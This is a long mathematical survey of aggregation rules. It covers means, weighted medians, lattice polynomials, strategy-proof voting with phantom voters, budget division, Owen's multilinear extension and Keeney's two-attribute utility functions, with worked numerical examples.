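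A more recent axiom system explains why an expert's weight should stay fixed when the group changes. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, consider a rule that assigns an output to every finite set of experts. They require only that when two disjoint sets merge, the output of the union is a weighted average of the two sets' outputs, with both weights positive. These weights may differ from one pair of sets to the next. They prove that if the possible outputs do not all lie on one line, each expert still has a fixed positive weight, and the output of any set is the weighted mean of its members' outputs.

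That proviso excludes the case where outputs are single numbers, for which Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi give a counterexample. Three experts have outputs 0, ½ and 1. Merging the first two gives ¼, the last two ¾, the first and third ⅜, and all three 7/16. Every merger satisfies the axiom. But the values ¼ and ¾ imply equal weights for all three experts, while ⅜ implies that the first has 5/3 the weight of the third. The theorem thus applies to experts who report probabilities for three or more outcomes, but not to experts who each report one number in [0,1].

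### Without strict monotonicity

A simple aggregation function need only be weakly monotone, whereas the Kolmogorov–Nagumo axioms require strict monotonicity. The minimum is continuous, symmetric, idempotent and decomposable, but it is not strictly increasing. At (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), for example, it stays at 0.2 when the second report rises to 0.6. The maximum is not strictly increasing either. Strict monotonicity is the only Kolmogorov–Nagumo axiom that excludes these two functions. It is debatable, because it lets every agent always move the result, which gives voters a reason to exaggerate.

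Fodor and Marichal (1997), in *On nonstrict means*, kept the other axioms and required only weak monotonicity. Marichal, in *Aggregation Functions for Multicriteria Decision Aid*, restates their theorem for decomposable sequences. On the unit interval, there are two numbers α ≤ β and a generator g on the interval from α to β, and three cases:

- If every report is at most α, a function Gₙ gives the result.
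- If every report is at least β, a function Hₙ gives the result.
- In all other cases, replace reports below α by α and reports above β by β, and take the quasi-arithmetic mean with generator g.

When α = 0 and β = 1, the third rule applies to the whole cube and the theorem reduces to the Kolmogorov–Nagumo theorem. When α = β = 0, Hₙ applies to the whole cube, and it can be the minimum or the geometric mean.

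Some rules between these extremes behave differently on different parts of the scale. Let α = 0.3, β = 0.7 and g(x) = x, with Gₙ the maximum and Hₙ the minimum. The reports (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) become (0.3, 0.5, 0.7), with mean 0.5. If the reports are (0.1, 0.2, 0.25), all below 0.3, the result is 0.25, and if they are (0.75, 0.8, 0.9), all above 0.7, the result is 0.75. The rule is continuous because the maximum of reports up to 0.3 equals 0.3 as soon as one of them does, and the minimum of reports from 0.7 upwards equals 0.7 as soon as one of them does. A panel using this rule would limit the influence of extreme reports when opinions differ and choose the least extreme report when everybody is at the same end.

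Fodor and Marichal also solved the corresponding problem for bisymmetry, again assuming symmetry. Marichal lists the decomposable case without symmetry as an open problem.

The median does not belong even to these larger classes. It is not strictly increasing, since raising the highest report does not change it, and it is not decomposable. Decomposability would require the median of (0.2, 0.5, x₃) to stay the same, for every x₃, when 0.2 and 0.5 are both replaced by their mean m. The median of (m, m, x₃) is always m, but the median of (0.2, 0.5, x₃) is 0.2 when x₃ = 0 and 0.5 when x₃ = 1, so no value of m meets the requirement.

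The median of three also fails bisymmetry. In the table with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), the row medians are 1, 1 and 0, whose median is 1, but the column medians are 1, 0 and 0, whose median is 0.

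## Medians and voting on a scale, 1907 to the present

The median is neither decomposable nor bisymmetric, so the case for it comes from voting rather than from the axioms for means. In *One Vote, One Value* (1907), a letter to the journal *Nature*, the English scientist Francis Galton considered a jury that must agree on a sum of damages and a council that must agree on a grant. According to Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, the difficulty is that the members name different sums and each member should have equal authority.

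Galton's answer was the median, because a majority thinks any smaller sum is too small and a majority thinks any larger sum is too large. The biography's chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes the objection that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". If eleven jurors would award £100 and the twelfth £1,300, the median is £100, but the average is £200, twice what almost everyone wants.

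In an 1899 paper, Galton had already proposed a way to estimate the median without asking anyone for a figure. The chair names two sums, A and a larger sum B, and counts the hands raised for less than A, for something in between, and for more than B. If opinions follow a normal distribution, these counts determine the median. Suppose 30% want less than £100 and 20% want more than £200. Then £100 lies 0.524 standard deviations below the median and £200 lies 0.842 above it, so the median is 100 + 100 · 0.524/(0.524 + 0.842) ≈ £138.

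Galton's best-known data concern a different problem, guessing the dressed weight of an ox at a cattle show. In *Vox Populi* (1907), which appeared a week after the letter, he analysed 787 guesses and gave the median as 1,207 pounds and the true weight as 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and found copying errors. The median was 1,208 pounds, and the true weight was 1,197 pounds, exactly the mean of the guesses. The old figures still appear, for example in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026).

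The mean was therefore the better estimate of this ox's weight, though one ox is weak evidence. Galton's main argument was about voting rather than accuracy. In *Ballot Box* (1907), he replied to a reader who had asked for the mean that a majority of voters would reject any figure except the median. He added that removing one value from a list moves the median by only half a place but can greatly change the mean of a short list.

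### Single-peaked preferences

Galton's argument needs an assumption about people's preferences. Without one, a juror whose ideal award is 0.2 could prefer 0.9 to 0.5. The Scottish economist Duncan Black supplied the assumption of single-peaked preferences in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making* (1948). An agent has single-peaked preferences if there is a best value p, the agent's peak, and the agent prefers the value closer to p among any two on the same side of p. The definition does not restrict how the agent compares a value below p with one above it.

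**Theorem (Black).** If the number of agents is odd and all have single-peaked preferences, the median m of their peaks beats every other value in a majority vote.

To prove it, take any value y > m. Every agent whose peak is at most m prefers m to y, because both lie on the same side of the peak and m is closer. These agents are a majority. For y < m, the same argument applies to the agents whose peaks are at least m. ∎

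The proof also works if agents are weighted instead of counted equally. With an even number of agents, the two middle peaks can tie, and the chair then has to decide (Vlek 2009, *Duncan Black*).

Black expected single-peaked preferences on numerical questions such as the school-leaving age. Such preferences are less plausible when a compromise is useless. Suppose a town can spend a low, middle or high amount on a school. One agent ranks the amounts low, middle, high, and another ranks them middle, high, low. A third would rather have a good school or none, and ranks them high, low, middle. Then low beats middle, middle beats high, and high beats low, each by two votes to one, so no amount beats both others. The third agent's preferences are not single-peaked, because the middle amount lies between the other two but is ranked last.

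The theorem also requires a single scale. When candidates differ in several respects, there may be no majority winner. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which the mean voter's favourite outcome still cannot be beaten if a challenger needs a 64% majority.

Political scientists have used Black's theorem to predict the policies of elected politicians, with limited success. *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* points out that a committee choosing a number is in a simpler position, because it can adopt any number in the interval and so can make the median its rule.

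### Weighted medians and ties

The weighted median needs a convention for ties. Let W be the total weight. The lower median is the smallest report t for which the agents reporting t or less hold at least W/2. The upper median is the largest report t for which the agents reporting t or more hold at least W/2. The weighted median is the average of the two. For reports (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) with weights (1, 1, 2), W/2 is 2, the lower median is 0.5 and the upper median is 0.9, so the weighted median is 0.7. If no coalition has exactly half the weight, the lower and upper medians are equal.

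To show that this is a simple aggregation function, it helps to start from an arbitrary simple game. Define

f(x) = max over winning coalitions S of ( min of xᵢ over i in S ).

The function f takes the minimum report in each winning coalition and returns the largest of these minima. This equals the highest value t for which the agents reporting at least t form a winning coalition. If those agents form a winning coalition, its minimum report is at least t. Conversely, if some winning coalition has a minimum of at least t, all its members report at least t, so by monotonicity the set of all agents who do so also wins. The function f is a simple aggregation function because it combines projections by finitely many minima and maxima.

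The upper median is f for the game in which a coalition wins with at least half of the weight, which is just its definition. The lower median is f for the game in which a coalition needs more than half. Indeed, the lower median is at least t exactly when the agents reporting less than t hold less than W/2, which means that those reporting at least t hold more than W/2. The weighted median is the average of two simple aggregation functions, and is therefore one itself. ∎

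For the game [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], for example, coalitions with members to spare can be left out, since adding members never raises the minimum. The formula becomes

f(x) = max{ min(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₃), min(x₁, x₄), min(x₂, x₃, x₄) }.

At (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6) the first three terms are 0.2 and the last is 0.5, so the weighted median is 0.5.

The definition with lower and upper medians comes from Kurz's earlier paper. Kurz's 2018 paper defines the median as the first report, in increasing order, at which the running total of weights reaches W/2. If the total is exactly W/2, the median is the average of that report and the next. This formula goes wrong when an agent has weight 0. Let the weights be (1, 0, 1), with x₁ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.8.

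| x₂ | 2018 formula | Lower and upper median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.21 | 0.205 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When x₂ is below 0.2, the running total reaches 1 at agent 1, the next report is 0.8, and the output is 0.5. Once x₂ rises above 0.2, agent 2 comes next and the output drops to about 0.2. The 2018 formula is therefore neither continuous nor monotone here, and it lets an agent with no weight affect the output. At x₂ = 0.2, its value depends on which of the two equal reports is placed first.

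Kurz writes that the formula gives a simple aggregation function. This is true if all weights are positive, because the next report in order is then the upper median, but it can fail otherwise. The paper's results on weighted medians exclude ties, so the error does not affect them.

### From medians to lattice polynomials

A lattice polynomial is a function built from the inputs using only minimum and maximum. Marichal (2007), in *Weighted lattice polynomials*, restates the classical result that each one is a maximum of minima, as above. Lattice polynomials therefore correspond exactly to simple games. With three agents there are 18, including the minimum and the maximum. Only four are weighted medians without ties, namely the three projections and the ordinary median.

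Games without weights also give lattice polynomials. If a coalition wins when it contains {1,2} or {3,4}, the function is max{min(x₁, x₂), min(x₃, x₄)}. This could describe a system with two backup lines of two components each, where a line is as good as its worse component.

A quota above one half favours low values. John Blair's *The Control of Oil* (1976) reports that the oil companies operating in Iran from 1954 used such a quota to set their total annual output. Each company named a level, and the consortium adopted the highest level that companies with at least 70% of the shares had matched or exceeded. This is the max–min formula for a weighted game with a quota of 70%. Companies with more than 30% of the shares could hold output down by themselves, but needed others to raise it.

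Weighted lattice polynomials also allow constants, as in max{min(x₁, 0.6), min(x₁, x₂)}. In this function agent 1 can raise the output to 0.6 alone, but needs agent 2 to go higher. Marichal shows that every weighted lattice polynomial has the form

f(x) = max over all sets S of min( a(S), min of xᵢ over i in S ),

where a(S) is the output when the members of S report 1 and everyone else reports 0. The minimum over the empty set counts as 1. The values at the corners of the cube thus determine the whole function. In the example, a({1}) = 0.6, a({2}) = 0 and a({1,2}) = 1.

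### Reports that nobody gains by changing

Black asked which value wins a vote when everyone votes sincerely. When a committee computes a number from its members' reports, however, members may misstate what they want. Suppose three members have peaks 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the committee takes the mean. Honest reports give 0.533. If member 3 reports 1, the mean rises to 0.567, which member 3 prefers. Member 1 can likewise benefit by reporting 0, which lowers the mean to 0.467.

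No agent can manipulate the median this way. Agent 3 can change it only by reporting a value below 0.5, which would lower it. Agent 1 can only raise it, and agent 2 already has the best possible result. A rule is strategy-proof if no agent with single-peaked preferences can gain by reporting something other than their peak, whatever the others report.

In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980), the economist Hervé Moulin found all the strategy-proof rules that use only the agents' peaks. The anonymous ones, which treat all agents alike, have a simpler form.

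**Theorem (Moulin, anonymous form).** An anonymous rule is strategy-proof if and only if there are constants α₀ ≤ α₁ ≤ … ≤ αₙ in [0,1] such that

f(x) = median(x₁, …, xₙ, α₀, …, αₙ).

Moulin called the constants phantom voters because they act like extra votes that never change. For a simple aggregation function, α₀ = 0 and αₙ = 1, and these two cancel, leaving n − 1 phantoms.

The phantoms have a concrete meaning. If k agents report 1 and the rest report 0, the outcome is αₖ. Choosing the phantoms therefore means deciding what happens when all agents are at the ends of the scale. For three agents at (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and two phantoms, some possibilities are:

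| Phantoms | Outcome | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.2 | minimum |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | median |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | maximum |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 unless all peaks lie on one side of it |

The last rule suits a group with an established policy of 0.6 that wants to change it only by unanimous agreement on the direction.

**Theorem (Moulin, general form).** A rule that depends only on the peaks is strategy-proof if and only if it has the max–min form with constants a(S) given above.

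The proof looks at one agent at a time. Fix the reports of everyone except agent i and consider the outcomes that agent i can bring about. These outcomes cannot leave a gap. If they skipped the values between c and d, two possible preferences could share a peak inside the gap, one favouring c and the other d. The rule uses only the peak, so it would give the same outcome in both cases, and in one of them the agent would gain by lying. The possible outcomes therefore form an interval from some a to some b. With an honest report the agent must get the best point of this interval, which is the peak if it lies inside and otherwise the nearer end. In a formula,

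f(x) = median(a, xᵢ, b),

where a is the outcome when agent i reports 0 and b the outcome when agent i reports 1.

Applying this equation to each agent in turn expresses f through its values at the corners. For two agents and a simple aggregation function, let r = f(1, 0) and s = f(0, 1). If agent 1 reports 0, the outcome is median(0, x₂, s) = min(x₂, s), and if agent 1 reports 1, it is median(r, x₂, 1) = max(x₂, r). So

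f(x₁, x₂) = median( min(x₂, s), x₁, max(x₂, r) ).

Two numbers thus describe every strategy-proof simple aggregation function of two agents. Conversely, if the median equation holds for an agent, that agent cannot gain by lying, because honesty already gives the agent the best available point. Marichal proved, independently of the voting problem, that the functions satisfying the median equation for every agent are exactly the weighted lattice polynomials.

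A simple aggregation function is strategy-proof if and only if it is an idempotent weighted lattice polynomial, which researchers in fuzzy measurement call a Sugeno integral. Idempotence does not have to be assumed separately, because the boundary values of a simple aggregation function guarantee that a(∅) = 0 and a(N) = 1, and the max–min formula then gives t whenever all agents report t.

Continuity also makes the result more robust. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011) showed that additional, discontinuous rules become strategy-proof if every agent ranks values only by their distance from the peak. The range of a continuous rule has no gaps, by the intermediate value theorem, so the conclusion for continuous rules still holds under this narrower assumption.

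Couceiro and Marichal (2008), in *Representations and characterizations of polynomial functions on chains*, prove that a simple aggregation function is a weighted lattice polynomial exactly when replacing any single report by the outcome never changes the outcome. The mean lacks this property. The mean of (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) is about 0.533, and replacing 0.9 by 0.533 lowers the mean to 0.411. The median has the property. For example, the median of the same reports is 0.5, and it stays 0.5 when 0.5 replaces 0.9.

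The weighted median is also not strategy-proof if ties can occur. With two agents of equal weight it is their mean, so at (0.2, 0.8) agent 2 can raise the result from 0.5 to 0.6 by reporting 1. Using the lower median restores strategy-proofness but favours low values. Adding a phantom vote at a fixed value such as 0.5 also works.

Border and Jordan showed in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity and Phantom Voters* (1983) that a differentiable strategy-proof rule of this kind must be dictatorial. Any such rule that several agents can influence has points where one agent's influence suddenly stops.

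### What happens if everyone exaggerates

The mean is easy to manipulate. In *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (2005), Régis Renault and Alain Trannoy studied what result it produces when all agents manipulate it. They treated the vote as a game and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports from which no agent can gain by deviating alone.

Suppose the equilibrium outcome is y. An agent whose peak is above y must be reporting 1, because otherwise a slightly higher report would move the mean closer to the peak. Likewise, an agent whose peak is below y must be reporting 0. Only agents with a peak exactly at y may report something in between. The outcome therefore satisfies

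share of agents with peaks above y ≤ y ≤ share of agents with peaks at or above y.

Only one y can satisfy both inequalities. If y and z were both solutions with y < z, then z would be at most the share with peaks at or above z, which is at most the share with peaks above y, which is at most y, contradicting y < z.

The solution is the median of the peaks and n − 1 phantoms at 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. For peaks (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) the phantoms are ⅓ and ⅔, and the outcome is 0.5. The agents reach it by reporting 0, 0.5 and 1, whose mean is 0.5. Strategic voting under the mean therefore gives the same outcome as applying the phantom rule to the agents' true peaks. The phantom rule is strategy-proof, so under it the agents have no need to exaggerate.

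The two rules agree at every corner of the cube, since both give k/n when k agents want 1 and the others want 0. The same argument covers every strictly increasing simple aggregation function, including those with unequal weights. The equilibrium outcome is given by the weighted lattice polynomial with the same corner values. For the quadratic mean with three agents, the phantoms are √(1/3) ≈ 0.577 and √(2/3) ≈ 0.816, so the peaks (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) give an equilibrium outcome of 0.577, whereas honest reports would give 0.606.

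This is a serious defence of the mean. Suppose 51 residents of a town want the whole budget spent in the south and 49 want it all spent in the north. The median gives the north nothing, while the mean gives it 49%, whether or not the residents vote honestly. By Border and Jordan's results, the evenly spaced phantom rule is the only continuous, anonymous and strategy-proof rule that divides the money in proportion to the votes when every resident wants all of it spent on one side. This follows from the theory above, because proportionality fixes the rule's values at the corners of the cube, and those values determine a lattice polynomial.

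However, the defence depends on agents predicting each other well enough to reach the equilibrium. If only agent 3 exaggerates, the honest agents are worse off, as in the move from 0.533 to 0.567. The phantom rule avoids this problem.

The mean can also outperform the median when each committee member knows something relevant to everyone's preferences. Rosar found that it gives higher total welfare if the information is uniformly distributed and the committee sets the range of permitted reports well. The median ignores how far the other reports lie from the middle, which protects against exaggeration but loses any information those distances carry.

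### Grading candidates

In *Majority Judgment* (2011), Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki apply the median to elections. Each voter grades every candidate on a common scale of words, such as Excellent, Very good, Good, Acceptable, Poor and Reject. This scale is ordinal, so a median suits it better than a mean. A candidate's majority grade is the median grade, or the lower of the two middle grades if the number of voters is even. The candidate with the best majority grade wins.

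Ties are common with so few grades. The method breaks a tie by removing one copy of the majority grade from each tied candidate and comparing the new medians, repeating this as often as necessary. Suppose five voters grade candidate A as Poor, Good, Good, Very good and Excellent, and candidate B as Poor, Acceptable, Good, Good and Very good. Both have the majority grade Good. After one Good is removed from each, the lower middle grade is Good for A and Acceptable for B, so A wins.

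A rule that takes the grade at any other fixed position in the ordered list would be strategy-proof too. If the rule takes the k-th lowest of n different grades, k voters can raise the result by changing their grade, and n − k + 1 can lower it. Taking the middle grade minimizes the larger of these two numbers. With the mean, nearly every voter can move the result in either direction.

By Moulin's theorem, voters have no reason to lie if they want each candidate's median grade to be as close as possible to their own opinion, but they may have one if they want a particular candidate to win. Suppose three voters give A the scores (0.6, 0.8, 0.3) and B the scores (0.7, 0.5, 0.4). The medians are 0.6 and 0.5, so A wins. Voter 1 prefers B and can make B win by lowering A's score from 0.6 to 0, which reduces A's median to 0.3.

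The method can also disagree with a direct majority vote. If A's scores are (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and B's are (0.8, 0.4, 0.6), two of the three voters score A higher, but B wins because its median is 0.6 and A's is 0.5. Black's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns a vote between points on one scale, not a comparison of two medians.

### Dividing a budget

Medians also cause problems when a group has to choose several connected numbers. *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, which covers groups that judge one issue or many, concludes that the median performs better overall than averaging but is still subject to some of the problems the paper identifies. For example, if three agents sharing a budget each want to spend everything on a different one of three items, the median for every item is 0 and none of the money is spent. Averaging always uses the whole budget, but agents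 can manipulate the result.

Freeman, Pennock, Peters and Vaughan, in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019), solved the problem with moving phantoms. For n agents, n + 1 phantoms start at 0 and move continuously up to 1. At each moment, the provisional amount for an item is the median of the n reports and the n + 1 phantoms. These amounts all start at 0 and end at 1, so at some point they add up to exactly 1, and the process stops there.

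One version, the independent markets mechanism, puts the phantoms at 0, t, 2t, …, nt, with a cap at 1, and raises t. Suppose three agents report the following budgets:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.267 | 0.333 |
| Independent markets | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

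The plain medians add up to only 0.8. With moving phantoms, the process stops at t = 0.3, when the phantoms are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. For item 3, the seven numbers in order are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and their median is 0.3. If agent 3 reports (0, 0, 1), the mean changes to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which is closer to agent 3's ideal. The independent markets mechanism still gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

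The rule is strategy-proof if agents measure their loss by adding up the absolute differences from their ideal budget. If an agent misreports while the phantoms stay fixed, then by Moulin's theorem the amount for each item either stays the same or moves away from the agent's ideal. The phantoms must then move to bring the total back to 1, which may reduce the agent's loss, but by no more than the misreport increased it. This second step fails for other measures of loss, such as straight-line distance.

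Strategy-proofness again forces a departure from the mean. With two items, the independent markets mechanism is the phantom rule with evenly spaced phantoms. If half the agents want to spend everything on item 1 and the other half want an even split, the mean gives item 1 a share of 0.75 but the phantom rule gives it 0.5, so the absolute differences over both items add up to ½. Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas showed that this is the worst case for two items, and that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee a smaller distance from the mean. For three items, they found a rule that stays within about ⅔ of the mean.

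Brandt, Greger, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong proved that no rule for dividing a budget can always be strategy-proof, proportional and efficient when agents judge a budget by the sum of its absolute differences from their ideal. Efficient means that no other budget would make some agent better off and none worse off. If each agent instead considers only the item with the lowest funding relative to the agent's ideal, the rule that maximises the product of the agents' utilities has all three properties, and it is strategy-proof even against groups that coordinate their reports.

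## Polynomial aggregators in game theory and utility theory, from 1972

The word "polynomial" has two meanings in the theory of aggregation. Lattice polynomials, which include the median, combine inputs by minimum and maximum, while ordinary polynomials combine them by addition and multiplication. Few functions are both. Couceiro and Marichal give x² on the unit interval as an example of an increasing function that is not a lattice polynomial. The median of three numbers is not an ordinary polynomial, because its slope changes abruptly. Below, "polynomial" alone means an ordinary polynomial.

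Around 1970, game theorists and decision analysts arrived at the same family of polynomials. The game theorists wanted to calculate voting power in large assemblies, and the decision analysts wanted to measure how people value outcomes that are good in some respects and bad in others.

### When a polynomial is a simple aggregation function

Every polynomial is continuous, so only the boundary values and monotonicity need checking. The value at (0, …, 0) is the constant term, which must be 0. The value at (1, …, 1) is the sum of the coefficients, which must be 1. Monotonicity means that no partial derivative is negative anywhere in the cube.

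Non-negative coefficients guarantee monotonicity, because the derivatives also have non-negative coefficients. A polynomial with no constant term and non-negative coefficients that sum to 1 is therefore a simple aggregation function. It is a weighted mean of monomials, none of which exceeds any input that appears in it, so the polynomial never exceeds the largest input.

The weighted sum of squares (x₁² + 2x₂² + 3x₃²)/6 and the monomial x₁x₂²x₃³ both meet this condition. Kurz places each in a larger family and computes each agent's importance for both families. The first family contains weighted sums w₁f₁(x₁) + … + wₙfₙ(xₙ), where each fᵢ is a simple aggregation function of one agent. The second contains products of powers of the inputs, with any positive exponents.

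In a monomial, unlike in a weighted sum, the effect of raising one report depends on the others. At (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), the derivative of x₁x₂²x₃³ with respect to x₁ is 0.5² · 0.9³ ≈ 0.18, but it would be 0 if agent 2 or agent 3 reported 0. Raising x₁ by 1% raises the output by 1%, and raising x₃ by 1% raises it by about 3%, because their exponents are 1 and 3.

Non-negative coefficients are sufficient but not necessary for a polynomial to be monotone on the unit cube. The polynomial x + y − xy has a negative coefficient, but its partial derivatives, 1 − y and 1 − x, are never negative on the unit square. It is the dual of xy. The dual of a polynomial is always a polynomial, but reversing the scale can introduce negative coefficients.

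Some polynomials have the right boundary values but are not monotone. For example, 3x − 2x² rises to 1.125 at x = 0.75 and then falls to 1. If the degree is at most 2, checking the derivatives at the corners of the cube is enough, because they are linear and so take their smallest values there. The derivative of ax + (1 − a)x² is a at 0 and 2 − a at 1, so this polynomial is monotone exactly when a lies between 0 and 2. For higher degrees, checking the corners may not be enough. The derivative of 6x − 15x² + 10x³ is 6 at both ends of the interval but −1.5 at x = 0.5.

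### Owen's multilinear extension

A game gives a value to each corner of the cube. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended it to the rest of the cube by a function that is linear in each variable. Linearity in x₁ means that

f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = (1 − x₁) f(0, x₂, …, xₙ) + x₁ f(1, x₂, …, xₙ).

Repeating this step for every other variable leaves only values at the corners, so there is exactly one such function:

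f(x) = sum over all coalitions S of v(S) · (product of xᵢ over i in S) · (product of 1 − xᵢ over i not in S).

Suppose each agent i independently votes yes with probability xᵢ. The two products together give the probability that exactly the members of S vote yes, so f(x) is the probability that the proposal passes.

Under majority rule with three agents, a proposal passes if exactly two agents vote yes or all three do. The probability is

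xy(1 − z) + xz(1 − y) + yz(1 − x) + xyz = xy + yz + zx − 2xyz.

At (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) the multilinear extension equals 0.1 + 0.45 + 0.18 − 0.18 = 0.55, while the median is 0.5. The two functions agree at every corner but differ inside the cube because they correspond to different dependence between the votes. If one number t is drawn at random from [0,1] and every agent with a report of at least t votes yes, each agent still votes yes with probability xᵢ, but the votes are no longer independent. The proposal then passes exactly when t is at most the median, which has probability 0.5. The median thus corresponds to one threshold for all agents, as does the Choquet integral, another extension of a game, while the multilinear extension corresponds to a separate random threshold for each agent.

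**Theorem.** Let v assign 0 or 1 to each coalition, with v(∅) = 0 and v(N) = 1. Its multilinear extension is weakly monotone if and only if v is.

To prove it, differentiate f with respect to xₖ. Because f is linear in xₖ, the derivative is the value at xₖ = 1 minus the value at xₖ = 0:

∂f/∂xₖ = sum over coalitions S without k of P(S) · (v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)),

where P(S) is the probability that, of the other agents, exactly the members of S vote yes. If v is monotone, no term is negative, so f is monotone. Conversely, if f is monotone, so are its values at the corners, which are the values of v. ∎

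The multilinear extension of every simple game is therefore a simple aggregation function. Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick (2008), in *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria*, give this argument for capacities, which can assign a set of agents any weight from 0 to 1, not just 0 or 1. They also show that the argument requires scores in [0,1]. If each of two criteria has weight 0.9 alone, the extension is 0.9x + 0.9y − 0.8xy, which equals 1 at (1, 1) but −1.8 at (3, 3), so scores on a longer scale have to be converted to [0,1] first.

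For a simple game, the derivative is the probability that agent k is decisive, meaning that the proposal passes with k's vote and fails without it. In the majority example at (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), it is 0.5 for agent 1, 0.74 for agent 2 and 0.5 for agent 3. At that point, the median responds only to agent 2. In the multilinear extension, every agent who is not null has some effect at every point inside the cube, because every combination of votes has positive probability there.

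### From probabilities to voting power

Owen wanted to calculate power in large games. The Shapley–Shubik index measures an agent's power by the chance that the agent is decisive when agents vote yes one after another in random order. Owen showed that integrating agent k's derivative along the diagonal of the cube gives agent k's index, as *The multilinear extension and the coalition structure value* (1993) recounts.

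This follows from giving each agent a random arrival time between 0 and 1. When agent k arrives at time t, each other agent has already arrived with probability t, so the chance that k is decisive is the derivative at (t, …, t). Averaging over t gives the chance that k is decisive in a random order.

In the game [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], agent 1 is decisive unless the other three all vote yes or all vote no. On the diagonal this has probability 1 − t³ − (1 − t)³ = 3t − 3t², whose integral from 0 to 1 is ½. By symmetry, the other agents have 1/6 each. The formula replaces a count of 24 orders with one integral. With ten agents, there would be more than three million orders to count.

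*Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value* (Owen, 1975) showed that the derivative at the midpoint (½, …, ½) gives the Banzhaf value, an agent's chance of being decisive when everyone else votes by a coin toss. Owen applied the result to the US electoral college, where citizens decide how their state votes and the states then elect the president.

Such two-stage systems are easy to analyse because committees with no common members vote independently. Their probabilities of voting yes become the inputs of the outer game's extension, and the chain rule gives the derivatives. When every member tosses a coin, a constant-sum committee votes yes with probability ½, so the outer derivative is also evaluated at the midpoint. With three states of three voters each and majority rule at both levels, a voter decides the state with probability ½ and the state decides the election with probability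 ½, so the voter is decisive with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. In a direct vote among all nine, the probability would be 70/256 ≈ 0.27. Jones and Wilson found in *Multilinear extensions and values for multichoice games* (2010) that this product rule fails when agents choose among more than two levels of support.

### Utility functions for two attributes

A utility function gives each outcome a number such that a person prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. Finding one directly is laborious when outcomes differ in several attributes, such as cost and safety, because the person may have to answer a separate question about every combination. Raiffa's *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives* (1969) described techniques for breaking the task into parts, with examples from transport planning and medical treatment. Ralph Keeney, whose doctoral thesis Raiffa supervised, developed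 the theory further, and their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* became the standard account.

Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, first assumed that a person's aversion to risk in one attribute, measured by −u″/u′, does not depend on the level of the other. Because this assumption requires a smooth utility function, Keeney replaced it with a more general condition, utility independence. Attribute 1 is utility independent of attribute 2 if the person's preferences between lotteries on attribute 1 are the same at every fixed level of attribute 2. The condition fails for someone who gambles freely with income while healthy but not while ill.

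**Theorem (Keeney).** Suppose each of two attributes is utility independent of the other. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities of the separate attributes, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, and let the overall utility u be 0 when both are worst and 1 when both are best. Then

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂,

where k₁ is the utility of the best level of attribute 1 with the worst of attribute 2, and k₂ is the utility of the reverse.

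The proof uses the fact that a utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit. With attribute 2 fixed at any level, the overall utility ranks lotteries on attribute 1 just as u₁ does, so it is a linear function of u₁. The same holds with the attributes exchanged. With attribute 1 at its worst, u rises linearly from 0 to k₂ as u₂ rises, so u = k₂u₂. With attribute 1 at its best, u rises from k₁ to 1, so u = k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂. Since u is also linear in u₁,

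u = (1 − u₁)k₂u₂ + u₁(k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂),

and multiplying out gives the formula. ∎

This utility function is Owen's construction with k₁ and k₂ in place of 0 or 1 at two of the corners. Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick point out that the two constructions match, so the coefficients of the utility function can be interpreted in terms of how much sets of attributes are worth.

The derivative of u with respect to u₁ is k₁(1 − u₂) + (1 − k₂)u₂, which is never negative if k₁ and k₂ both lie in [0,1]. The same holds for u₂, so u is then monotone. The condition is also necessary, because the derivative is k₁ at u₂ = 0 and 1 − k₂ at u₂ = 1, and exchanging the attributes gives the other two bounds, k₂ ≥ 0 and k₁ ≤ 1. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) notes that multilinear utility functions can be non-monotone. For example, with k₁ = 1.2 and k₂ = 0.3,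 improving attribute 2 from worst to best lowers the utility from 1.2 to 1 when attribute 1 is at its best.

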